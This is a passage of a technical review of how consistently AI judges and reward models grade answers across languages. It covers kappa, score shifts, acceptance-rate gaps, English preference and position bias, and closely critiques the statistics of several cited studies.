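Fu and Lu (2026) balanced the material in *When Languages Disagree* by pairing each question at random with its right answer or a wrong one. Their kappas need careful reading, however. On a set of story endings, they report that GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29. If it was wrong in 5.4% of cases per language on average, two languages could disagree on at most 10.8% of items, and kappa on balanced material would be at least 0.78. Fu and Lu may have calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right instead of from the verdicts themselves. That would make the data unbalanced again, since nearly all the verdicts were right.

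### Right and wrong answers in 23 languages

Liu, Fan and Fu, two of whom had run the 2025 experiment, published a clearer result in November 2026 in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*. They took 311 multiple-choice questions, each in 23 languages, from Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They paired each question with its correct option and, separately, with one wrong option, chosen at random and kept the same in every language. The judge saw the question and all four options, and had to decide whether the proposed one was correct. This made 622 judgments per language, half of which should be "yes".

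The study compared three judges. GPT-6.1, from OpenAI, ran at low reasoning effort, and Qwen3.8-27B ran with its reasoning switched off. Both had to reply with a single word. Jev is a decision model, which outputs a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-6.1 on this task, which is the main reason to consider it. All three judges received instructions in English. In a separate test with Jev, translating the instructions made little difference.

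| Judge | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict as in English | Accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% | 82.9% |

With balanced material, a kappa of 0.95 means that verdicts match in roughly 97.5% of all language pairs. GPT-3.5's verdicts on reading comprehension matched almost as often, at 96%, but its kappa was 0.14.

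Much of GPT-6.1's consistency comes from its accuracy, because a judge that is nearly always right will rarely give different verdicts in different languages. If its mistakes had been independent across languages, its kappa would still have been about 0.85. Its actual kappa was 0.95, so it also tended to make the same mistakes in every language. These shared mistakes raise consistency without improving accuracy. For example, if GPT-6.1 rejects a student's correct answer in English, it would probably reject it in Hindi too.

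The gaps between languages were much larger for the cheaper judges. GPT-6.1's accuracy was 97.3% in English and 93.1% in Yoruba, its weakest language. Jev's fell from 93.6% to 74.9% and Qwen's from 89.9% to 68.8%. Jev's verdicts in Yoruba matched its English verdicts on only 77.5% of answers. But its verdicts in Albanian, which the dataset also classes as low-resource, matched on 96.8%, so a language's resource level alone does not explain the gaps.

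### New errors and corrected errors

A verdict that differs from the English one is not necessarily wrong, since the English verdict may have been the mistake. Because Liu and colleagues knew which answers were right, they could sort every change from English into one of four types:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| New error | accepted in English, rejected in the other language | rejected in English, accepted in the other language |
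| Corrected error | rejected in English, accepted in the other language | accepted in English, rejected in the other language |

A new error is a false rejection if the answer was right and a false acceptance if it was wrong. Liu and colleagues expressed each type as a percentage of all the answers judged, then averaged the percentages across the languages in each resource group. The low-resource languages were Albanian, Burmese, Odia, Swahili, Tajik, Welsh and Yoruba.

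In those seven languages, Jev's verdict went from right in English to wrong on 10.5% of answers, and from wrong to right on only 1.4%. False acceptances made up 8.25 of the 10.5 percentage points, compared with 1.88 points in high-resource languages and 2.22 in mid-resource ones. Half of all the answers were wrong to begin with, so Jev correctly rejected about one in six wrong answers (16.5%) in English but accepted them in the low-resource languages. For GPT-6.1 the figure was 1.03 points, or about one in fifty wrong answers. This difference in false acceptances accounts for 78% of the gap between the two judges' consistency in low-resource languages.

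Qwen mostly made the opposite mistake. In all three resource groups, its verdicts differed from its English ones mainly because it rejected right answers. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong option and Qwen rejected the right one, although both had judged the two options correctly in English. GPT-6.1 judged both correctly in both languages. If a school used these judges to mark a test, Jev would give some Welsh speakers marks they had not earned, while Qwen would take marks away from others. Kappa counts both kinds of error in the same way, so a tester needs a breakdown by type of error to know whether students are gaining or losing marks.

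The breakdown also shows how much a test with only correct answers can miss. Jev could not have made false acceptances under Fu and Liu's design, because there were no wrong answers to accept. Its new errors in low-resource languages would have affected only about 4.5% of the answers, so it would have looked far more consistent than it is. Qwen's false rejections would still have been visible. The 2025 results may likewise have missed judges that were too lenient in low-resource languages.

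Jev's errors are partly predictable because it tends to assign lower probabilities to its wrong verdicts. Liu and colleagues tested sending the low-probability cases to another model.

### What the 2025 and 2026 results show together

The studies behind the rise from about 0.3 in 2025 to 0.95 in 2026 used different models, tasks and sets of languages, so the rise does not measure progress. The change in test material alone could account for a large part of it. GPT-4o's verdicts on reading comprehension matched in 91% of language pairs, with a kappa of 0.37. If Fu and Liu had added an equal number of wrong answers, and GPT-4o had rejected most of them and been just as consistent on them, its kappa would have been about 0.82, close to Jev's in 2026.

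Still, the two studies support some firm conclusions. In 2025, some widely used models gave different verdicts on the same correct answer in different languages, often enough to matter, and lopsided verdicts cannot explain Llama's mathematics results. By late 2026, at least one model could check factual answers with nearly the same results in 23 languages, including several low-resource ones. Smaller and cheaper judges could not, so one model's consistency is no evidence that another is consistent.

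The 2026 figures apply to questions with one right answer. A judge that can produce that answer in every language can check the proposed option against it, and its verdicts will match. An essay or a job application has no single right answer, so a judge has to assess its qualities against a standard that may vary by language. Liu and colleagues also had the three judges rate the quality of responses in 47 language varieties, but the responses were not parallel across languages, so the ratings cannot show whether equivalent work would get the same score. The ratings correlated only modestly with those of human readers, at about 0.3.

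Among these studies, only Fu and Liu's 1-to-5 version provides direct evidence on grades. Kappa was lower for grades than for yes/no verdicts in 20 of 25 comparisons, and they suggest giving judges fewer options where consistency is important. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because Fleiss' kappa treats grades as unrelated labels. A 4 in English and a 5 in Thai count as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Having five options also creates more ways to miss an exact match.

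A pass mark of 6 turns the marks out of ten from the previous section's test set into pass/fail verdicts. Most of the answers are worth between 3 and 8, so neither verdict should dominate. The tester can calculate kappa between the English and Swahili verdicts, and again between two runs in English. If kappa is 0.70 between the languages and 0.72 between the English runs, the change of language has added little to the judge's ordinary inconsistency, but it has added a lot if kappa between the English runs is 0.95.

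Comparing the marks themselves requires a measure that accounts for the size of each difference, such as AC2, the weighted version of Gwet's coefficient. Such a measure does not distinguish a consistent shift in scores from differences that cancel out, so the tester also has to average the signed differences.

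## Measuring whether scores run higher in some languages

To estimate a score shift from n parallel answers, let d be each answer's Swahili score minus its English score. Then:

shift = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n

When the judge has graded every version five times, the tester should average the five marks before comparing languages, because grading one answer repeatedly does not increase the number of answers in the sample.

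The tester should also keep each answer paired with its translation in the analysis. If scores in the two languages correlate at 0.8, a paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with five times as many answers.

With more than two languages, Zhou and colleagues estimate an offset for each one:

offset = average score in that language − average score over all languages

Averages treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. They also understate leniency near the top of the scale, where the judge has no higher grade to give. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for separating a rater's strictness from the quality of the work, avoids both problems. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and AI raters of summaries:

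log [P(score is c + 1) ÷ P(score is c)] = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between c and c + 1

A tester can measure a language effect by treating the judge in each language as a separate rater and estimating how severe each one is. If the judge's severity is 0.7 logits lower in Hindi than in English, the odds that the same answer gets a 4 rather than a 3 roughly double, since e^0.7 is about 2.

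Some agreement statistics are affected by a constant difference between two sets of scores, and others are not. In *RADAR* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek scored the same 6,594 chatbot responses from 0 to 10, and Gemini's scores were about 1.4 points higher. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much the scores reflect the responses rather than the rater, was 0.62 in its "consistency" form and 0.48 in its "absolute agreement" form, because only the latter counts a constant difference between raters as error. A tester can calculate both forms for one judge's scores in two languages, and a gap between the two values indicates that scores run higher in one language.

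### Why pairwise accuracy cannot reveal a shift

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the better response above the worse one. Suppose that Hindi adds a constant c to every score. Then:

better + c > worse + c exactly when better > worse

Adding a constant c to every score in one language doesn't change how a judge ranks responses within that language, or how accurate the ranking is. A judge that gives two responses 6 and 4 in English, and 9 and 7 in Hindi, ranks them correctly both times. But the worse response in Hindi, with a 7, outscores the better one in English, with a 6. The constant cancels only when both responses are in the same language. *Fairness or Fluency?* tests mixed-language pairs, where the constant can change which response scores higher.

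Developers still validate multilingual judges by their pairwise accuracy. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training models on their own multilingual responses, for example, uses M-RewardBench to check one reward model and two AI judges this way. High accuracy on that benchmark is evidence that these models can tell good responses from poor ones, but not that they score every language on the same scale.

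In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared pointwise and pairwise judgments of the same texts in order to select good web pages for training language models. They translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and 200 into Spanish, then had GPT-4o rate each text from 1 to 10 and, separately, choose the better text in each pair. They told it to judge the content regardless of language. They averaged 20 runs for every judgment, which removes most of the run-to-run variation.

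The pairwise judgments hardly changed with translation, but the pointwise scores varied considerably, mainly for texts that scored between 3 and 6. Chen and colleagues attribute this variation to subtle effects of translation and conclude that pairwise judgment is more reliable. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they keep the top 10% of pages within each language and never need to compare an Arabic score with a Spanish one, as a school with a single pass mark would. The pairwise results would have looked just as stable if every Arabic text had scored two points too high. The researchers present the pointwise scores as scatter plots without an average difference, so it is also unclear how much of the variation was a consistent shift in one direction and how much was scatter.

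### Zhou and colleagues' measurements

The most detailed measurements of score shifts come from Zhou and colleagues. They used 100 items from each of four categories (ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety) in English and 22 other languages. Four AI judges scored the responses from 1 to 5: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, which was trained for multilingual judging. Zhou and colleagues prompted the judges for an absolute quality score without giving criteria. They translated the prompt into the language of each response, so the prompt's language changed along with the response's. Four reward models, built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, scored the same material without any instructions.

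These are the averages for ten of the 23 languages:

| Language | AI judges, 1–5 scale | Reward models, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | +0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

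Hindi accounts for much of the AI judges' shift of 0.4 to 0.5 points, since scores for the other 22 languages differ by at most 0.31 points. But averaging the four judges smooths out larger differences between languages in each judge's scores. On safety items, the gap between a judge's highest and lowest language was 0.46 points for Qwen and 0.97 for M-Prometheus, and on harder chat items, Llama's gap was 1.14.

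The reward models' scores have no common scale, so Zhou and colleagues standardised them. Their figures imply that one unit is the standard deviation of a model's averages across languages and categories. Individual scores vary much more than these averages, so the 1.08-unit gap between Greek and English is much smaller relative to the spread of individual scores. Language alone explained between 0.7% and 16.5% of the variance in individual scores, depending on the model and category, and about 4% on average.

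The reward models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and its average reward score was −0.81, and the linear correlation was −0.58. The association was weaker for the AI judges. None of the 23 languages is low-resource by the study's classification, which puts 17, including Hindi and Arabic, in the high-resource class and six in the middle. The correlation is therefore little evidence about low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Writing systems may also affect scores, because the five languages with the highest reward scores (Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian) all use non-Latin scripts, though Chinese is near the bottom. English may score low partly because its responses are the only ones that aren't translations.

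The pattern also varied by judge. According to Zhou and colleagues, Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic score in the top quarter of languages with nearly every judge. M-Prometheus is a clear exception. Averaged over the four categories, it scored English fourth-highest of the 23 languages and Arabic fourth-lowest. Language averages correlated at 0.59 between two reward models built on the same Llama model, and near zero between some other pairs of judges. A tester therefore has to measure the shift for the particular judge in use.

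### Acceptance rates under one threshold

A shift in scores matters most when decisions depend on a fixed threshold. For each model and category, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of a held-out sample, then calculated the acceptance rate, which is the share of responses in each language that scored above the threshold. If language had no effect, the acceptance rate would be about 50% in every language.

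Skywork-LLaMA-8B, a reward model, accepted 23% of the English safety responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Its pairwise accuracy on the same category was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of this gap in acceptance rates.

One of the safety items asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better response challenges the premise, and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-LLaMA ranked the responses correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse one −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues report that the threshold blocks the English version and lets the Ukrainian one through. That is hard to reconcile with the median scores they report for the model's safety items, which are −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. A median threshold near those values would accept both versions, unless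 the figures come from different sets of items. The eight-point difference between the two versions is still large.

The gaps between the highest and lowest acceptance rates for the reward models were:

| Category | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 |
| Harder chat | 43.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 |
| Safety | 36.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe 43 points as the maximum gap, but these figures appear to be averages over the four reward models. Skywork-LLaMA's gap between English and Ukrainian is 44 points, which exceeds both that maximum and the 36.9 for safety.

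Part of any such gap is chance. With 100 items per language, each acceptance rate has a standard error of about 5 points, or roughly 3 after removing the variation due to shared items. The highest and lowest of 23 rates would then differ by about 12 points even if language had no effect. Gaps of 34 or 43 points are well beyond that. A tester who compares many languages should calculate how much spread chance alone would produce.

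These rates are not estimates of how much harmful text a real filter would let through. A median threshold accepts half of the responses by design, and a safety filter would normally be stricter. The safety category also includes harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, for which the worse response is an unnecessary refusal. (Separate thresholds for each language would shrink the gaps, at the cost of having to identify the language first.)

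### Leniency or missed faults?

Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse response from each pair. They chose these because their scores are more spread out, while good responses tend to cluster near the top of the scale. But a higher score for a bad answer can come about in several ways. In this invented example, a judge marks one weak and one strong answer out of ten:

| Behaviour in Swahili | Weak answer, English → Swahili | Strong answer, English → Swahili |
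|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 3 → 4 | 8 → 9 |
| Misses faults | 3 → 4 | 8 → 8 |
| Guesses more | 3 → 4 | 8 → 7 |

A test with only weak answers would show the same one-mark shift in all three cases. Subtracting a mark from every Swahili score would correct the first judge but make the other two unfair to good students.

There is evidence that judges miss more faults in some languages. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, planted matched flaws in titles and summaries in seven languages, for instance by reversing a statement or swapping one thing for another. They then measured how far the scores of ten models fell:

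drop = average score of the original − average score of the flawed version

Most of the models reacted most strongly in English and less in the languages the study classes as low-resource (Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu). GPT-3.5 was an exception, as its largest drops for flawed titles were in Urdu. The models are old, but several belong to the same families as Zhou and colleagues' judges. If a judge misses a fault in Hindi that it would penalise in English, the Hindi response scores higher even if the judge is no more lenient in Hindi overall.

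The pairwise results also suggest that the difference between languages is not a constant shift in scores. Such a shift would leave accuracy unchanged, but Skywork-LLaMA's accuracy on ordinary chat was 99% in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Only one of the eight evaluators averaged more than 90% over the two categories that Zhou and colleagues report, although they describe accuracy as above 90% and stable across languages. They also count a tie as correct.

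Another possible explanation is that the judges are guessing. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, warns that noisier measurement in translation can pull an average towards neutral and make a model look less biased than it is. In grading, the same effect would raise the scores of bad answers and lower those of good ones. It could explain some of the higher safety scores, where the AI judges' English average was 2.59. It is less convincing for ordinary chat, where the average moved further from the middle of the scale, from 3.72 in English to 4.14 in Hindi, unless a judge defaults to 4 when it is unsure.

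*Lost in Translation* used reworded English as a control. Item scores for the original English correlated at 0.48 with scores for the reworded version and at 0.23 with scores for translations, so translation changed the scores more than rewording did. The reworded answers in the falling-stone test set allow the same comparison. The tester should also calculate the shift in scores separately for weak and strong answers, which M-RewardBench would also allow.

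### Newer judges

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two more recent judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the second with its step-by-step reasoning switched on:

| Judge and category | Highest minus lowest language, 1–5 scale | Rank correlation with resources | Acceptance gap, points | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 | Hindi, Hebrew, Greek | English, Korean, Japanese |
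| GPT-4.1-mini, harder chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 | Hindi, Vietnamese, Hebrew | English, French, Japanese |
| Qwen3-32B, safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 | Hindi, Persian, Hebrew | English, French, Italian |
| Qwen3-32B, harder chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 | Hebrew, Hindi, Greek | French, English, Italian |

Reasoning did not remove the shift. Qwen3-32B's range on safety items was wider than any of the four original judges'. GPT-4.1-mini did better. Its 14-point acceptance gap for harder chat is close to what chance might produce, but the correlation with resources suggests the shift is real.

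Both of the models that Zhou and colleagues call frontier judges date from April 2025 and are well behind the leading systems of December 2026. Studies of newer models have mostly measured other things. Liu and colleagues do not report whether GPT-6.1's quality ratings ran higher in some languages. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 2,156 English and 1,471 non-English comparisons. Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.18 on the English comparisons and 0.22 on the others, and the other four judges also did about equally well on both. But the judges only chose between responses, so the test could have missed a difference in how generously they grade each language, however large. It is therefore an open question whether current leading models grade some languages more generously.

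### Results in the opposite direction

Lower-resource languages do not always receive higher scores. Mehrabi and colleagues had four open models grade mostly human-written reference texts in English and 18 low-resource African languages. With a plain prompt and rubric, the low-resource languages averaged 0.35 points more than English in mathematics and 0.10 more for summaries, but English averaged 0.25 more for answers to questions and 0.06 more for translations. When the judges reasoned step by step, English averaged 0.54 points more in mathematics.

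These differences are less certain than those Zhou and colleagues reported. The mathematics sets had only eight problems per language, and some of the other tasks used different texts in different languages. Many scores were also close to 5, which left little room for a shift. Mehrabi and colleagues report an overall advantage of 0.10 points for English under the plain prompt, but that figure includes machine translations into African languages, some of which may have deserved low marks. Without the translations, the average difference across the four tasks is about −0.04 points, slightly in favour of the low-resource languages.

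The two studies may be compatible, because one scored flawed responses and the other mostly scored good ones. A judge that reads a language poorly could miss faults in bad work and also score good work too low, like the third judge in the invented example. Judges also differed in Liu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where Jev became more lenient in low-resource languages and Qwen3.8-27B became stricter.

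*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes two reward models as biased towards English and one as biased towards Chinese, and suggests that each bias follows from the language of the model's training data. The study measured how consistent each model's scores were when the prompt was in a given language, not how high they were. Its findings therefore don't contradict the low English scores in Zhou and colleagues' study, because a model can be most consistent in English and still give English its lowest scores.

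### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

Models usually perform worse in languages with less training text, so one might expect lower scores there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model holds a response to a looser standard when it is less sure what good writing looks like in that language. They test the idea by dividing each reward score into four parts:

score = content + β × uncertainty + language baseline + noise

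Content is the score that the response would receive if language played no role. The language baseline is whatever a language adds to every score after accounting for uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, the researchers took the underlying language model of each reward model and added up its surprise at every token of the response:

uncertainty = −Σ log P(token | request, earlier tokens)

Languages with higher totals tended to have higher reward scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 with the four reward models combined, and between 0.35 and 0.67 for each model by itself.

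Zhou and colleagues then fitted three regressions for each model and category. The first predicts the score from uncertainty, the second from language, and the third from both. If uncertainty fully explained the shift, adding language to the first regression would not improve it. These are some of the results, as shares of the variance in scores that each regression explains:

| Reward model and category | Uncertainty alone | Language alone | Both |
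|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| URM-LLaMA, safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork-Gemma, ordinary chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Skywork-LLaMA, harder chat | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |

Adding language produced a statistically significant improvement in 15 of 16 cases, the exception being URM-LLaMA on safety.

A further test compared responses within each language. If uncertainty raises scores, responses that are less predictable to the model should score higher. With URM-LLaMA, they scored higher in all 23 languages on safety but lower in all 23 on harder chat. Zhou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is linked to the shift but cannot fully explain it.

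The tests are weaker than they look because none of the regressions includes the content term. Within one language, a longer response has more tokens and therefore more total surprise, whether or not the model is uncertain. The slopes may mostly reflect whether a reward model gives longer responses higher scores in a given category. A fairer test would compare the same response across all 23 languages and check whether its score is higher in languages where its surprise is higher. Because the data are parallel, this only requires adding a separate baseline for each item to the regression.

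### Is total surprise a fair measure?

Zhou and colleagues considered dividing the total by the number of tokens and decided against it. Models break text in less familiar languages into more tokens, so the division could cancel the uncertainty they wanted to measure. They have a point, since two versions of a response carry the same content even if one has twice as many tokens. But their figures for URM-LLaMA suggest that the total measures little except the number of tokens:

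| Language | Total surprise | Surprise per token | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | about 278 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | about 210 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | about 150 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | about 107 |

The total and the number of tokens are both 2.6 times as high for Hebrew as for English. A reward model that gave higher scores to sequences just for being longer would produce the same correlation.

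The values per token are also implausibly high. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a surprise of ln(128,000), or about 11.8. A value of 33 would mean that the model predicted ordinary text, even in English, far worse than random guessing would, so there is probably an error in the calculation. The totals for Skywork-LLaMA and BTRM-Qwen2 are similarly large, while Skywork-Gemma's, at 559 to 954, look more realistic. Its correlation between surprise and score was 0.65 on safety items but −0.66 on reasoning items.

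Measures that don't depend on token probabilities provide better support. Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgments per item from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement had higher average scores, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.65, though the correlations for individual items were only 0.19 and 0.24. URM-LLaMA also scores five attributes of a response, and the spread between those scores correlated with the total score at 0.73 across languages and 0.92 across items. The 0.92 correlation may be partly a result of arithmetic, since scores for attributes with different weights can spread out as the total rises.

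It is plausible that uncertainty makes a judge more generous, but this is unproven. Languages with less training text differ from English in many ways, including script, token count and the judge's ability to spot faults, and a correlation across 23 languages cannot separate the effects of these differences. Qwen3.8-27B's strictness in low-resource languages also suggests that uncertainty does not always make a judge more generous.

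## Comparing two answers written in different languages

A scholarship panel that receives one application in English and another in Swahili may use an AI judge to decide which is stronger. Developers also use AI judges to choose between a multilingual chatbot's replies in two languages when selecting training data. If the judge is biased toward one language, it can choose the weaker application or reply.

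Search tools already rank texts in different languages against each other. Rerankers, the models that sort search results by relevance, tend to favour English and the language of the query, according to *All Languages Matter* (2026). But when *LAMAR* (2026) ranked the same documents in twelve languages, the Chinese version came first for 16.4% of English queries and the Thai version for 13.3%, both above the 8.3% expected from an even split.

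A judge can also be right to prefer an answer in the language of the request. *MM-Eval* (2024), a set of tests for judges, treats a response as worse if it mixes words from other languages into the language of the prompt. A tester therefore has to decide first whether language is a criterion. The tests below are for cases where language should not count.

### English answers against 14 other languages

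In January 2026, *Fairness or Fluency?* tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, on MMMLU, a set of exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. For each of 11,478 questions, the researchers paired the correct option with a wrong one. The judge had to reply "1" or "2" and could not call a tie.

In the setting where both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges were close to guessing. Judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, even though the researchers class Italian as having fewer resources. The researchers therefore suspect that closeness to English helps. The accuracy gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering, and among the largest in psychology,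 business and economics.

In the other setting, an English answer competed with one in another language. The researchers calculated the preference for English as:

English preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Suppose a judge compares English answers with Swahili answers, and the English answer is the correct one in half of the pairs. The judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the Swahili answer is. It therefore picks English in 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 60% of all pairs. Its preference for English is 20 points, the difference between the two accuracy rates.

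When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers, whether or not those answers were correct. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still preferred English almost every time, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the language of the question, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language.

The study concludes that the language of the answers matters more than the language of the question. On average, accuracy fell more when the correct answer was not in English than when the question was not. For French and Portuguese, putting the question in that language even raised every judge's accuracy. But these averages can hide an influence of the question. This invented judge leans towards whichever language the question is in:

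| Question | Accuracy, English answer correct | Accuracy, Swahili answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 85% | 75% |
| In Swahili | 75% | 85% |

Each row and each column averages 80%, so neither language seems to have any effect. M-Prometheus shows a similar reversal. A tester therefore has to try questions in both languages, even if the language of the answers has the larger average effect.

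Faulty translations may account for some of the preference for English answers. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked 144 MMMLU items across six languages and found major defects in 38, including 23 whose answer options no longer matched the originals. Mistranslation can make a correct answer wrong, but it rarely makes a wrong answer correct. Defects therefore lower accuracy mainly when the non-English answer is supposed to be the correct one, which looks the same as a preference for English.

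This problem is less likely in a later experiment, *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026), because native speakers corrected the translations. Models were shown a picture and two captions, one of which had a detail wrong, such as a giraffe in place of an elephant. When the wrong caption was in English and the correct one was in one of 13 other languages, most models leaned towards the English caption. Gemma 3 had the strongest preference and Qwen 3 the weakest. MMMLU's defects are therefore not the only cause of the preference for English, though they may have exaggerated it.

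### Does predictability explain the preference?

Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token, so predictable text has low perplexity. AI judges tend to favour low-perplexity text, so they might prefer English answers just because English is more predictable to language models.

To test this, *Fairness or Fluency?* had each judge answer the questions freely. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the two options in the style of the judge's own answer, and the researchers measured the perplexity of only the words that carried the option. Otherwise, an option could have had high perplexity just because its phrasing was unlike the judge's. They then fitted two regressions to the same verdicts:

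1. preference = a + b × perplexity difference
2. preference = a + b × perplexity difference + language term

Preference is the log probability of choosing answer 1 minus that of choosing answer 2. The perplexity difference is also a difference of logs. The language term is a separate constant for each language paired with English. As with Zhou and colleagues' regressions on uncertainty, the question is whether adding language improves the fit. An F-test checks this, where R² is the share of variance that a regression explains, N is the number of language constants and n is the number of comparisons:

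F = [(R² of 2 − R² of 1) ÷ N] ÷ [(1 − R² of 2) ÷ (n − 2 − N)]

When M-Prometheus compared English answers with Chinese ones, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge tended to choose the more predictable answer, but perplexity explained only 9% to 16% of the variance. At the same perplexity difference, it was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding a language term improved the fit most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

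The size of the improvement matters more than its statistical significance. With 14 languages and 10,000 comparisons, even a rise in R² from 0.120 to 0.123 would be significant.

The researchers also acknowledge that noise in their perplexity figures could make language look more important than it is. If the figures understate how unfamiliar Yoruba is to a judge, the analysis attributes the difference to language itself. Averaging over tokens may add to the problem, which is why Zhou and colleagues used totals instead. Perplexity as measured here explains part of the preference, but a better measure might explain more.

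### Switching the language of the whole comparison

*Does the Judge Prefer English?*, from June 2026, used LLMBar, a set of 419 items that test whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows an instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each instruction and both responses in Chinese, and again in a mixture of Chinese and English, with orders to preserve every error. Because both responses changed together, this part of the study measures how stable a verdict is and not which language wins. In the table, a tie counts as half right:

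| Judge | Accuracy: English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed: Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

The study has no repeated English runs, so ordinary variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature zero, may explain some of the changed verdicts. Such variation is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, because, judging from the figures, about 10% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts were right in English but wrong in Chinese, and only about 4% changed in the other direction. Excluding 19 items with suspicious changes in length or numbers lowered the rates of changed verdicts only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

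Every prompt told the judge not to favour a language, and *Fairness or Fluency?* gave its judges a similar instruction. The instruction clearly doesn't remove the effect of language. It may reduce the effect, but neither study ran the judges without the instruction to find out.

### Pairs that should tie

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* also compared the languages directly. Each judge saw the better response in English next to its Chinese translation, in both orders, and should have called a tie. These are the counts out of 838 verdicts per judge:

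| Judge | Tie | English wins | Chinese wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 817 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 801 | 6 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 776 | 26 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 690 | 22 | 126 |

Chinese won more often than English with every judge, though the differences for DeepSeek and Gemini could be due to chance. These results are compatible with those of *Fairness or Fluency?*, which used other judges, short exam answers and a forced choice between right and wrong. A judge might rate two good answers as tied but still favour English when forced to choose. These models also handle Chinese well, so the result may not hold for Yoruba.

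A tie test is less informative if the judge rarely calls ties. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. The judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but when they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. With a judge like this, the tester should look at which language wins rather than how often the judge fails to call a tie.

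### Separating order from language

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position, usually the one shown first. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in 12.1% of English comparisons, 14.9% of Chinese comparisons and 18.1% of comparisons in mixed text. *Lost in Translation* found that position bias roughly doubled outside English in two of three families of image-reading judges. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports a small test in which a Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs, but the pairs came from only ten texts per language.

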